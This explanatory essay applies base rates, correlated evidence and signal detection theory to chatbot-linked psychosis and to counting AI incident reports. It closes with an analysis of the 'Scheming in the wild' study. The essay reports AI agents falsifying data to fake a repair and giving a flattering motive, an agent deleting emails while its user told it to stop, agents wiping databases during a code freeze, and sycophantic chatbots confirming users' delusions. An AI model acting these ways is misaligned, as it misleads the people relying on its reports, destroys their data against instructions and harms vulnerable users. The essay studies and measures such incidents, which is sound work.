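| 500 | 500 | 19.3 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1 |

With ρ at 0.2, the 50 reports about photographs count as about five, and their combined ratio is about 25 instead of a quadrillion. If one update in 100 has a fault like this, the reports raise the probability that this one does to about 20 per cent, which is enough to take seriously but far from proof. Another 450 such reports would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, or five here. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) gives the same limit for experts whose opinions are equally correlated.

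The guide is rough because ρ is usually a guess, since nobody can determine it from a set of posts, and because the formula describes a simple average in which every report has the same weight. Suppose 40 of the 50 reports are copies of one post and the other ten are independent. The average correlation between pairs is then 0.64, and the formula gives an effective number of 1.6. The right answer is 11, the number of independent reports after merging the copies. Deduplication should therefore come first, and the formula should apply only to the reports that remain.

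The effective number also doesn't determine how often a majority is right. *The Phases of Hierarchy* describes a group that sometimes copies one opinion and otherwise judges independently. Suppose such a group has 51 people, each right 70 per cent of the time, who all copy one member in a fifth of cases. The correlation between any two people's judgements is 0.2, so the group counts as about five independent people. Five independent people would reach a wrong majority 16 per cent of the time, but this group does so only about 6 per cent of the time, because it has 51 separate opinions in the other four-fifths of cases.

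Retelling creates another kind of dependence. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) models it as several sources that each pass on a separately garbled version of one original. Comparing fifty retellings may help reconstruct what the first witness said, but it cannot reveal anything the witness did not know. The same limit applies to a monitor that uses ten copies of a language model to grade one screenshot.

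Information can even return to the person it came from. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) cites earlier work on networks of estimators, in which an estimator gets its own estimate back as part of another's and counts it again as new information. Something similar may happen when a user suggests an idea, a chatbot agrees, and the user takes the agreement as a second opinion.

### Psychosis among chatbot users

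Since 2025, journalists and doctors have described people who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. Many call this "AI psychosis", although *The Parallel Consultation* points out that it is not an established diagnosis. Psychosis means losing touch with reality, typically through delusions or hallucinations. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports that a group called the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases, using a broad definition that covers high confidence in outlandish beliefs.

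News coverage makes the cases hard to count. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) traced 71 news articles about psychiatric harm, including suicides, to 36 cases. Of the 61 articles whose evidence could be classified, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, and one relied mainly on police or medical documents.

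Vaccine safety researchers have a method for judging counts like these. When millions of people receive a vaccine, some will fall ill soon afterwards by coincidence, so the researchers compare the cases they observe with the number they would expect anyway:

expected cases = people exposed × time at risk × background incidence

*Rare cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome after COVID-19 vaccination* describes how the German regulator uses the comparison. If reports of an illness significantly exceed the expected number, the regulator treats this as a signal that needs further study but does not yet conclude that the vaccine caused the illness.

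*International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies of adults aged 18 to 64 and found 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to OpenAI's chief executive, whom Raicu quotes. If those users had average risk and the chatbot had no effect on them, about 213,000 would still develop psychosis for the first time each year.

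The 300 cases are a tiny fraction of that number, but this does not clear chatbots, because they include only people whose story somebody connected with a chatbot and passed on to one project. The true number of new psychosis cases among ChatGPT users might be 213,000, or well above it. If the chatbot raised the incidence by just 1 per cent, more than 2,000 extra people a year would become psychotic. Nobody would see them in the totals, because the 95 per cent confidence interval around the pooled incidence alone runs from 176,000 to 254,000 expected cases. Jongsma and colleagues also found that the measured rate depends heavily on how researchers look for cases. Studies using population registers reported nearly ten times the rate of some disorders that studies of people arriving at clinics did, although that estimate is very imprecise.

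Timing is less useful as evidence about chatbots than about vaccines. A vaccine dose is given on a known date, so researchers can count illnesses in the few weeks after it. If someone uses a chatbot every day, any psychotic episode will come within a day of a conversation, whether or not the two are connected.

### Five rates that measure different things

OpenAI has better data on its users than any outside project. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is 560,000 people if there are 800 million users. The 560,000 include people who have been ill for years, people with mania, and people whose messages merely looked like signs of illness, and the same person can appear week after week. Dividing this figure by the roughly 4,100 first episodes expected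 each week gives 137, but for these reasons the ratio doesn't show how much ChatGPT multiplies the risk of psychosis.

Some of the flagged users are probably well. OpenAI compares its detection to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 300 users in every million show signs of psychosis or mania. A system that catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.046 per cent of everyone else will flag 240 people correctly and about 460 by mistake. In total it will flag 0.07 per cent of users, and about two-thirds of those flags will be wrong.

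Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, from December 2022 to April 2026. They found 28 patients whose psychosis had apparently worsened with chatbot use, 17 of them in their first episode. They judged that chatbots had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients and set off new symptoms in three who had previously been healthy. All but four of the interactions came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. But that period covers more than half of the study, and chatbot use and news coverage were both growing.

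A Danish team searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, some through eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the work, says in Aarhus University's *New research* that part of the rise over time is probably due to staff becoming more aware of chatbots. He also thinks the 38 are "the tip of the iceberg", because the team could find only what staff had written down. Stimulated reporting can make a rise look larger than it is and still miss many cases.

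Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* estimated how common AI psychosis is by asking 4,156 readers whether anyone close to them had shown signs of it. They described 77 cases. Assuming that each reader has about 150 friends, relatives and colleagues, that is one person in 8,000, which the blog rounds to one in 10,000 a year. As a check, readers also answered questions about identical twins and people named Michael, and their answers came close to the known rates. Of the 60 cases described clearly enough, only six involved someone with no known risk factors who had become fully psychotic. Counting only such cases lowers the estimate to one in 100,000.

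| Source | Figure | Share of whom | What counts as a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.07% | Users active in a given week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause |
| Aarhus University | About 0.07% | Patients of a Danish psychiatric service | Notes suggesting that a chatbot harmed the patient's mental health |
| Bergson and colleagues | 0.013% | Mental health patients at one US medical centre | Notes suggesting that chatbot use made psychosis worse |
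| Astral Codex Ten | 0.01% a year, or 0.001% if strict | People close to the blog's readers | Signs that a reader noticed and linked to AI |
| Jongsma and colleagues | 0.027% a year | Adults aged 18 to 64 | A first psychotic disorder, with or without a chatbot |

The first two figures match by coincidence. Bergson and colleagues write that their estimate "converges" with OpenAI's, but one figure is a share of psychiatric patients over three years and the other is a share of all users in one week, so they could match exactly without either being evidence for the other.

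An observed-to-expected comparison works best with the survey, which has a rough denominator. Its readers' circles contained about 623,000 people, among whom we would expect about 166 first episodes of psychosis a year even without AI. Many of the people having those episodes would have been using chatbots. The six strict cases, or even all 77, could therefore be ordinary psychosis in people who also used chatbots, or they could be real cases of harm. We can't tell which from the survey.

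The method performs poorly even with far better data. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* tested it on large medical databases, using outcomes that vaccines do not cause and artificial risks that the researchers had added. Most analyses overestimated risks. They raised false alarms for 20 to 100 per cent of the harmless outcomes and missed up to 20 per cent of the artificial risks. A correction removed most of the false alarms but led to more misses. Serradell, Fretta and colleagues (2025), in *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool*, report that manufacturers of COVID-19 vaccines did not discover any new safety concerns this way, although the method helped them examine concerns that had come up elsewhere. These researchers work for the manufacturers and have an interest in that conclusion. In one of their examples,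 a regulator asked a company to count sepsis together with a rare inflammatory syndrome. Sepsis is more than a hundred times as common, so the result was impossible to interpret. A count of "AI psychosis" that mixes schizophrenia, mania and eccentric theories of physics has the same problem.

### Did the chatbot cause it?

Even if psychosis were clearly more common among heavy chatbot users, that would not show what caused it. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 and gave them a screening questionnaire for psychosis risk. Those with high scores were no more likely than others to have tried generative AI, but 22 per cent of those who had tried it used it several times a day, compared with 10 per cent of low scorers. Among the heaviest users, 47 per cent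 had high scores, against 26 per cent of the rest. Chatbots may have raised those scores, but people who are already becoming unwell, or who are lonely or sleeping badly, may also turn to chatbots more. A survey taken at one time cannot show which came first.

A detailed case can be better evidence on this point than a large count. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis. Over eight weeks he became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from US tariffs. ChatGPT repeatedly confirmed these beliefs. He had no personal or family history of mental illness and had not used drugs, and seven months after leaving hospital he was well and working full-time. The case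 rules out several other explanations and gives an order of events. But young men without a psychiatric history also developed mania before chatbots existed, and we can't know whether he would have done so without ChatGPT.

Researchers can rerun the chatbot's side of a conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed about 391,000 messages from 19 affected users. Those logs are better evidence of what the chatbots wrote than anyone's recollection. *DelusionEval* (2026) then took conversations from 18 people who reported delusional spirals and gave the earlier messages to newer models, whose replies still showed behaviours associated with such spirals. This is a reproduction in the sense of the evidence table, but only of the chatbot's behaviour, not of how the replies affect a person.

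*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling* presents a mathematical model in which a chatbot that tends to agree can make even a perfectly rational user very confident in a false belief. Forcing the chatbot to state only facts reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, presumably because the chatbot can still choose facts that please the user. The model shows that this mechanism could work but doesn't measure how often it does.

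There is good evidence that chatbots have endorsed delusions, and fairly good evidence that this has worsened some people's existing illness. The evidence that chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well is much weaker, and there is no sound estimate of how many such people there are. Bergson and colleagues call for studies that follow patients over time and include their chat logs, which would at least show whether the delusion or the heavy use came first.

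### When nobody knows the base rate

One objection to this arithmetic is that new AI behaviour has no known base rate. There are decades of data on psychosis but none on, say, agents that copy themselves to another server. Any prior would be a guess, and applying Bayes' rule might only make the guess look scientific.

The next table gives the answer for several priors to show when the guess matters. It uses the ratios from the coding agent: 1,000 for a bare report, 10,000 for a report with a shared conversation, and 1,000,000 for a report with a matching system log.

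| How often the behaviour occurs | Bare report | Report and shared conversation | Report and system log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 session in 100 | 91% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1 session in 10,000 | 9% | 50% | 99% |
| 1 session in a million | 0.1% | 1% | 50% |

Two people who disagree about a bare report may both be reasoning correctly from different priors, and arguing over the report will not settle the disagreement. If the report comes with a log, someone who thinks the behaviour happens once in 10,000 sessions and someone who thinks it happens once in 100 will both be almost sure the report is true. It is often useful to ask how rare the behaviour would have to be for the report to be more likely false than true. That threshold is about one session in 1,000 for a bare report and one in a million for a report with a log.

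The likelihood ratios may be as uncertain as the priors. If mistaken reports of some strange new behaviour are ten times as common as assumed, the ratio for a bare report falls from 1,000 to 100, which has the same effect as a prior ten times lower. Some base rates are easier to estimate than they seem, because researchers can look for the behaviour in a large sample of conversations. Futurism's *Psychosis Epidemic* quotes one such study, which found severe "reality distortion potential" in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The study measured the potential to distort a user's beliefs, not how many users came to harm.

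Extremely small priors need the most care because the analysis behind them could be wrong. If AECL had started from its figure of one in a hundred billion for the Therac-25, even evidence with a likelihood ratio of a million would have left the chance of a real failure at one in 100,000, and the company could have explained away almost any burn. Suppose AECL had instead allowed a 1 per cent chance that its safety analysis was mistaken and that the true rate was one treatment in 10,000. The prior would then have been about one in a million, and the same evidence would have raised the chance of a real failure to 50 per cent.

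## How much evidence each decision needs

A 9 per cent chance that the coding agent deleted a customer's folder is enough to justify having an engineer open the log, but not taking the agent away from everyone who uses it. Withdrawing the agent by mistake would do far more harm than needlessly opening a log. Signal detection theory provides a way to take both the probability of an incident and the harm from a mistake into account.

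The theory grew out of radar work in the Second World War, according to CREATE (2022), a security research centre at the University of Southern California that proposes using it in aviation security. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, described an observer who watches a fluctuating voltage for a fixed time and must decide whether it contains a signal or only noise. They showed that the best receiver calculates a likelihood ratio from the voltage, and that the observer should report a signal when the ratio passes a chosen level. Tanner and Swets (1954), in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, applied the idea to people trying to see a light against a lit background.

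### Real and false reports overlap

Suppose an AI company receives 10,000 complaints, each about a different feature of its products, and 1 per cent of them describe real incidents. Staff score each complaint on the strength of its evidence, giving points for details such as a linked conversation or an exact time. Real incidents score higher on average, but a careful customer's mistaken complaint can outscore a careless customer's accurate one. The scores would form two overlapping bell curves, one for false complaints and one for real incidents. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this overlap with a simplified example about eye pressure. Normal eyes range from 0 to 40 and eyes with glaucoma from 10 to 50, so a reading of 25 could come from either.

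Discriminability, or d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. When d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the score is useless. When d′ is 1.5, a randomly chosen real incident scores higher than a randomly chosen false complaint 86 per cent of the time. This rises to 98 per cent when d′ is 3.

The company then needs a threshold, the strength of evidence above which it acts. Every decision has one of four outcomes:

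| | The company acts | The company does not act |
|---|---|---|
| The incident was real | Hit | Miss |
| The incident was not real | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In an illustration from Swets and colleagues, doctors screening for breast cancer call a woman back if her probability of cancer exceeds 5 per cent. They find 80 of every 100 cancers but also call back 20 of every 100 healthy women. If they lower the threshold to 2 per cent, they find 95 cancers but call back 50 healthy women. Only better evidence, meaning a higher d′, can reduce both errors. A monitoring team with few false alarms may therefore have excellent evidence, or it may be dismissing most of the reports it receives.

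### Setting the threshold

Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the best threshold by comparing the average result of acting with the average result of doing nothing. If the incident is real, acting gains the value of a hit and avoids the cost of a miss. If it is not real, acting gives up the value of a correct rejection and adds the cost of a false alarm. Acting makes sense when the possible gain, multiplied by the probability that the incident is real, exceeds the possible loss, multiplied by the probability that it isn't. Bayes' rule turns this comparison into a minimum likelihood ratio for the evidence:

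threshold = (P(not real) / P(real)) × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

The two probabilities come from the base rate. Rare incidents raise the threshold and costly misses lower it.

For the company's complaints, the odds against a real incident are 99 to 1. When the company decides whether to take a first look, a false alarm wastes an hour of somebody's time, while a miss may leave a dangerous fault in place. If correct decisions have a value of zero and a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 99 × 1/500, or about 0.2. The company should therefore look even at a complaint whose evidence is somewhat more typical of false complaints than of real incidents. With d′ at 1.5, it will examine 97 per cent of the real incidents and 63 per cent of the false complaints.

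Switching off a feature is different because it harms customers who depend on it, whether or not the complaint was true. If a false alarm does half as much harm as a miss, the threshold is 99 × 1/2, or about 50. Only 3 per cent of real incidents and 0.04 per cent of false complaints reach it.

These percentages come from converting each threshold to a cut-off score. If the average false complaint scores 0 and the average real incident scores d′, the cut-off is d′/2 + ln(threshold)/d′, where ln is the natural logarithm. The cut-off for a first look is −0.33, below the average false complaint's score. The cut-off for switching off a feature is 3.35, far above the average real incident's score of 1.5.

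The table adds two other actions. All the costs are invented, and d′ is 1.5 throughout.

| Action | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold | Probability that justifies acting | Real incidents that pass, of 100 | False complaints that pass, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record the complaint | 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.02% | Nearly all | 9,590 |
| Investigate it | 500 | 0.2 | 0.2% | 97 | 6,230 |
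| Warn users | 20 | 5 | 5% | 38 | 340 |
| Restrict the feature | 2 | 50 | 33% | 3 | 4 |

No single threshold would work for all four decisions. If the company recorded only the complaints that justified a restriction, its database would have seven entries. Restricting every feature that deserved a first look would switch off more than 6,000 that had nothing wrong with them.

With evidence this weak, lowering the threshold to restrict more than 3 faulty features out of 100 would do more harm than good, given the harm we assume each kind of error does. Better evidence would help much more. With the threshold still at 50, raising d′ to 3 lets through 58 real incidents and about 25 false complaints, and raising it to 4 lets through 85 real incidents and about 14 false complaints.

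The right threshold also depends on the base rate, but organisations often don't adjust it. Swets and colleagues describe early HIV blood tests, whose manufacturers set thresholds for screening donated blood. Doctors later used the same thresholds to diagnose people, although wrongly telling somebody they may have HIV is a much worse mistake than wrongly discarding a pint of blood. Infection rates ranged from about 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If the consequences of each error were the same in both groups, this difference alone would lower the best threshold from about 3,000 to nearly 1. One drug company declined an offer of software that would have let doctors calculate a threshold for their own situation.

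A surge can change the base rate in the same way. In the earlier example of the coding agent in the news, the number of false reports for every true one rose from 10 to about 17, so the evidence needed to justify any given action rose by two-thirds. If a faulty update had caused the surge, the evidence needed should have fallen instead.

If nobody sets a threshold, each staff member will use a different one. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians to find the cracks. Among the 121 who used ultrasound, some raised almost no false alarms and others reported cracks in nearly every specimen that had none. Swets and colleagues saw no sign that anyone had controlled the technicians' thresholds. Average accuracy also varied greatly between bases.

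### A cheap look, then an expensive one

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives doctors a model for deciding when to gather more evidence. It sets two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the lower "testing" threshold, the doctor neither tests nor treats. Above the higher "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor treats without testing, because a test is unlikely to change the decision enough to justify its risks. Between the two, the doctor tests and bases the decision on the result.

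The AI company's test is a search of its logs. Its first look passed 97 real incidents and about 6,230 false complaints. Suppose a search confirms 99 per cent of real incidents and wrongly confirms one false complaint in 1,000. The company then confirms about 96 real incidents and six false complaints, so it can restrict 96 faulty features instead of three. Searching the logs for all 10,000 complaints would have confirmed 99 real incidents, but it would have taken nearly 3,700 more searches.

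If the first look used a stricter threshold of 1 instead of 0.2, the company would search the logs for about 2,320 complaints, of which 77 are real. It would do about 4,000 fewer searches but miss 19 more incidents, or roughly 210 searches avoided for each additional miss. If a miss is as bad as 500 searches, the stricter threshold is the worse choice.

The number of investigators may set the threshold before anyone weighs missed incidents against extra searches. If the company can search the logs for only 500 complaints, even the 500 with the strongest evidence will include just 43 of the 100 real incidents. That limit implies a threshold of about 4, which would be right if missing a real incident were as bad as doing 24 searches. If managers believe a miss is much worse than that, they have too few investigators.

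Two stages of checking can still give an unreliable answer. Swets and colleagues describe a company that screens its employees for HIV when about 0.3 per cent are infected, and follows every positive result with a more expensive confirmatory test. On estimates published in 1991, someone who tested positive twice still had only a 13 per cent chance of being infected. The two tests together had a likelihood ratio of about 50, which was too low for such a rare condition. The second check should also make different mistakes from the first, because two reviewers who look at the same doctored screenshot will probably both believe it.

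### What rarity does to the people who look

The people who apply an evidence threshold do not keep it constant. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search for targets in images somewhat like airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did.

Fleck and Mitroff tested one explanation for this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool, such as a hammer, among pictures of toys, birds, fruit and clothing. Ten of them could press a key to correct their previous answer.

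| Share of images with a tool | Images each person saw | Tools missed, no correction allowed | Tools missed after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 200 | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 31% | 10% |

People who could not correct themselves repeated Wolfe's result, but rarity had no statistically significant effect on those who could. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. The groups were small and each person saw only 20 tools in the rarest condition, so the experiment could have failed to detect a moderate effect. Wolfe's team also found that miss rates stayed relatively high when people were penalised for answering too fast.

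The volunteers without a correction key also raised fewer false alarms as tools became rarer, from 0.70 per cent of the images without a tool to 0.06 per cent. Putting these averages into the standard model gives a d′ of about 3.7 in all three conditions, but a threshold that rises from about 9 to about 170. On this reading, the volunteers could tell tools from toys just as well when tools were rare, but demanded stronger evidence before reporting one. Some increase was sensible, since the formula raises the threshold from 1 to 49 over the same range if both errors are equally bad. But the experimenters had told them that missing a "dangerous" item was the error to avoid, which calls for a much lower threshold than they used.

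*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same pattern. Rare targets made people's thresholds much stricter, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but had no reliable effect on d′. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

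It is less clear whether professionals are affected. Fleck and Mitroff cite a 2003 study in which rarity made no significant difference to how accurately readers of medical images detected disease. They also note that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, so hasty key presses are unlikely to explain what they miss. More recent papers contradict the 2003 result, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists radiologists and airport screeners among those affected. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which airport screeners searched five sets of bags, of which only the fourth contained many weapons. The screeners found a larger share of the weapons in that set and kept some of that improvement in the fifth, where weapons were rare again.

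People may be even more likely to miss very rare items. In a baggage-screening game, players spotted illegal items 92 per cent of the time when the items appeared in more than 1 per cent of cases, but only 27 per cent of the time when they appeared in less than 0.15 per cent, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Part of the gap could be because players had less chance to learn what the rarest items looked like. Someone reviewing AI complaints for a kind of failure that has happened only twice before has the same problem.

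Most remedies for the tendency to miss rare targets have worked poorly. Wolfe's team tried seven, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known cancers to the images caught no more cancers than having two people read each scan. Asking volunteers to point out the item most like a target in every image, even when there was no target, worked better. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, this greatly reduced the tendency to miss rare targets in three experiments with about 40 people each. A team reviewing incident reports could do something similar by ranking each day's reports from strongest to weakest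 before anyone rejects one, although nobody seems to have tested this on incident reports.

A drop in real cases can also make reviewers less strict rather than more. This can happen when people sort items one at a time and never learn whether they were right. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced the difference to feedback, and Caruso and colleagues likewise found a larger shift towards strictness when people learned the answer after every image. People who review incident reports seldom learn whether the ones they rejected were true, so in a quiet month they may become less strict than the laboratory results suggest and start to record trivial faults as incidents.

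*Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that people need less evidence to call something a target when targets are common. If reviewers expect more of the reports to be real during a surge, they could accept weaker ones while publicity is bringing in more false reports.

### What false alarms do to the people who respond

Designers of alarms usually set a very low threshold to miss as little as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach and warns that most of the resulting alarms are false, so operators may respond more slowly or stop responding, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In computer security, often more than 95 per cent of the alarms from intrusion detection systems are false, according to *Cry Wolf* (2020), which introduces software for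 experiments on the analysts who handle them. The AI company's first look would have the same problem, since over 98 per cent of the complaints it passes on are false.

*The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness to alarm* describes an experiment in which researchers played alarm calls to wild Western Australian magpies, some of which could also see a snake. After eight calls, the time the birds spent vigilant had fallen from 59 to 9 per cent when there was no snake, and from 72 to 56 per cent when there was one.

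Results with people are less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* tested warning sounds in moving road scenes. In its second experiment, some warnings sounded when there was no hazard, and participants ignored the warnings whether they were mostly right or often wrong. If false alarms reduced trust gradually, participants should have trusted the more reliable warnings more. The paper cites some simulator studies in which drivers responded less to systems with more false alarms, and others in which the rate made little difference. In another study it cites, false alarms helped because drivers who had learned to distrust the system coped better when it missed something. Frequent false alarms probably do harm in many settings, but nobody can yet say how many an incident team can tolerate.

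### The dispute over what errors cost

People who favour a low threshold argue that a missed incident can cause irreversible harm, as it did to the Therac-25 patients, while a false alarm usually wastes time and money that somebody can make up for. They add that a miss would often hurt people other than those who decide whether to act.

When real incidents are rare, a low threshold for acting can produce too many false alarms. Cracks in aircraft wings are so rare that even a fairly strict threshold can ground an unworkable number of sound planes, although the stakes, which Swets and colleagues describe as "lives versus dollars", seem to favour grounding a plane on slight evidence. Landy describes the same conflict for baggage screeners, who have reason to set a low threshold because of what a bomb could do, but also a high one because bombs are so rare. False alarms can also damage a company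 that did nothing wrong and make the public less likely to believe the next warning.

Part of this disagreement disappears once each side says which action it means, since someone can want every complaint recorded and still want strong evidence before a product is withdrawn. Philosophers debate whether moral values should influence how much evidence scientists require. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) propose using signal detection theory to work out how much influence those values should have, and point out that the theory cannot set a threshold without the base rate. A company therefore cannot work out how much evidence is enough from "better safe than sorry" or "innocent until proven guilty" alone.

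The rest of the disagreement depends partly on the size of the cry-wolf effect, because the formula treats each decision separately and false alarms may affect later ones. Suppose a false alarm in the company's first look loses one hour and a miss loses 500. If every false alarm also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a later miss, it loses 1.5 hours on average, and the threshold rises only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. If the chance is 1 in 100, the average loss is six hours and the threshold rises to about 1.2 percent. Dismissing reports can also do later harm by discouraging people like the Eltroxin patients from reporting again.

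Catastrophic failures are the hardest to deal with, because nobody knows how bad to count them as being. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for restricting a feature at a 1 per cent base rate is about 0.0001, and the company should restrict it after almost any complaint. The decision then depends on a guess about how bad a miss would be, and hardly at all on the evidence.

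That number is often too high, because the formula uses the benefit of acting on a real incident, which may be much smaller than the total harm of the disaster. If switching off one feature would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, the calculation should include only that fraction of the catastrophe's harm. Acting on a false alarm can also do extreme harm, for instance if a hospital relies on the feature.

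It can be easier to start with the decision and work out how much worse a miss would have to be than a false alarm to justify it. When the evidence gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that a complaint is real, restricting the feature is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 999 times as bad as a false alarm. Two people who put that ratio at 5,000 and 5 million will both restrict the feature. If one puts it at 50 and the other at 5,000, they will disagree, but a log search could bring them to the same decision. Both would restrict the feature if the search moved the probability to 10 per cent, and neither would if it moved the probability to 1 in 100,000.

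## Testing whether a rise in reports is a rise in failures

The evidence needed before acting on a complaint depends on how common real incidents are. A surge in complaints may mean that incidents have become more common, or only that more people are complaining. The Loss of Control Observatory is a useful test case because its researchers have published how they count incidents. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and found 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold rise.

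### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The Observatory's software collected a post if it mentioned AI, included an image or a link to a shared chat, and used a word that suggested misbehaviour or alarm. The researchers built the misbehaviour list from 175 base terms. Some are specific, such as "reward hacking" and "exfiltrate", but the list also includes common words such as "plan", "problem" and "feedback". The alarm list includes "yikes", "wtf" and a skull emoji. A search this wide brings in mostly irrelevant posts, so a cheap language model screened them, with instructions to keep borderline ones.

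| Stage | Posts or incidents left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts that passed the screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts that scored 5 or more out of 9 | 895 | 0.49% |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 | 78% |

A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each remaining post with its images and scored the evidence for "scheming" or related behaviour. The researchers define scheming as covertly pursuing misaligned goals. A score of 3 means that an ordinary error is at least as plausible as scheming. A score of 5 requires clear evidence and a scheming-related explanation that is more plausible than a mundane one, though the behaviour may be minor or the evidence partial. One post scored 8 and none scored 9.

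The scoring instructions contain most of the protection against fakes and mistakes. Advertising, jokes, posts without a transcript and most cases in which the user set out to provoke the behaviour should score 0. If two scores seem plausible, the model must choose the lower, and if a post could show either scheming or an ordinary error, it must assume an error. The researchers also removed posts that the model classed as experiments. But these filters depend only on how a post looks, so a well-made fake could pass them. The researchers looked into the background of some incidents, but they mention contacting the people who posted only as a further step that some uses of the data might need.

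The instructions include no warning about confessions, although several of the published examples rely on them. In one, a coding agent repeatedly claimed to have fixed a fault in a dashboard, invented data to make the repair look successful, and then said it did this "so you'd stop being angry". A reader can check the invented data against the transcript, but the only evidence for the motive is the agent's own explanation, which is weak evidence.

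Software merged duplicates by grouping posts with similar wording, then combining groups that shared some vocabulary and named the same product and kind of action within 60 days. The researchers reviewed every group of three or more posts and list Claude Opus 4.6 as their tool. Merging removed 197 posts, more than half of them about one event in which an agent running on the open-source program OpenClaw deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user told it to stop.

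The review correctly separated six cases of Claude deleting users' data, which the software had merged into one, but it also wrongly split a group of five posts about Replit into five incidents. Two of those posts describe the deletion of a database of more than 1,200 executives during a code freeze, two describe a later case in which the agent wiped a codebase, and one is a round-up of damage by several companies' agents. The database is evidently Jason Lemkin's, which Replit's agent deleted in July 2025, three months before the study period began. The study therefore counts that deletion twice, once in October and once in December. A few extra incidents hardly change a total of 698, but they show that the study counts incidents by when people posted about them rather than when they happened.

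The researchers acknowledge other limits. X users are disproportionately technology professionals, many developers can't share transcripts from work, and the evidence for some incidents is a model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its answer. They also accept that the most harmful cases may not be scheming. For example, an agent at Amazon's cloud business caused a 13-hour outage by deleting and recreating an environment, and poor judgement could explain this as well as a hidden goal could. The distinction matters less for counting failures, because the outage was a failure either way.

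### Splitting the 4.9-fold rise

The study includes two other series from X, which help to show how much of the rise came from people simply posting more.

| | First 32 days | Last 32 days | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts mentioning AI and a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |
| Posts that passed the screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Incidents per 1,000 screened posts | 2.1 | 6.0 | 2.9-fold |

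The 4.9-fold rise is the product of the 1.7-fold growth in screened posts and the 2.9-fold growth in the share judged credible. If that share had stayed at its first-month level, the last month would have had about 112 incidents, so the growth in screened posts doesn't explain the other 207.

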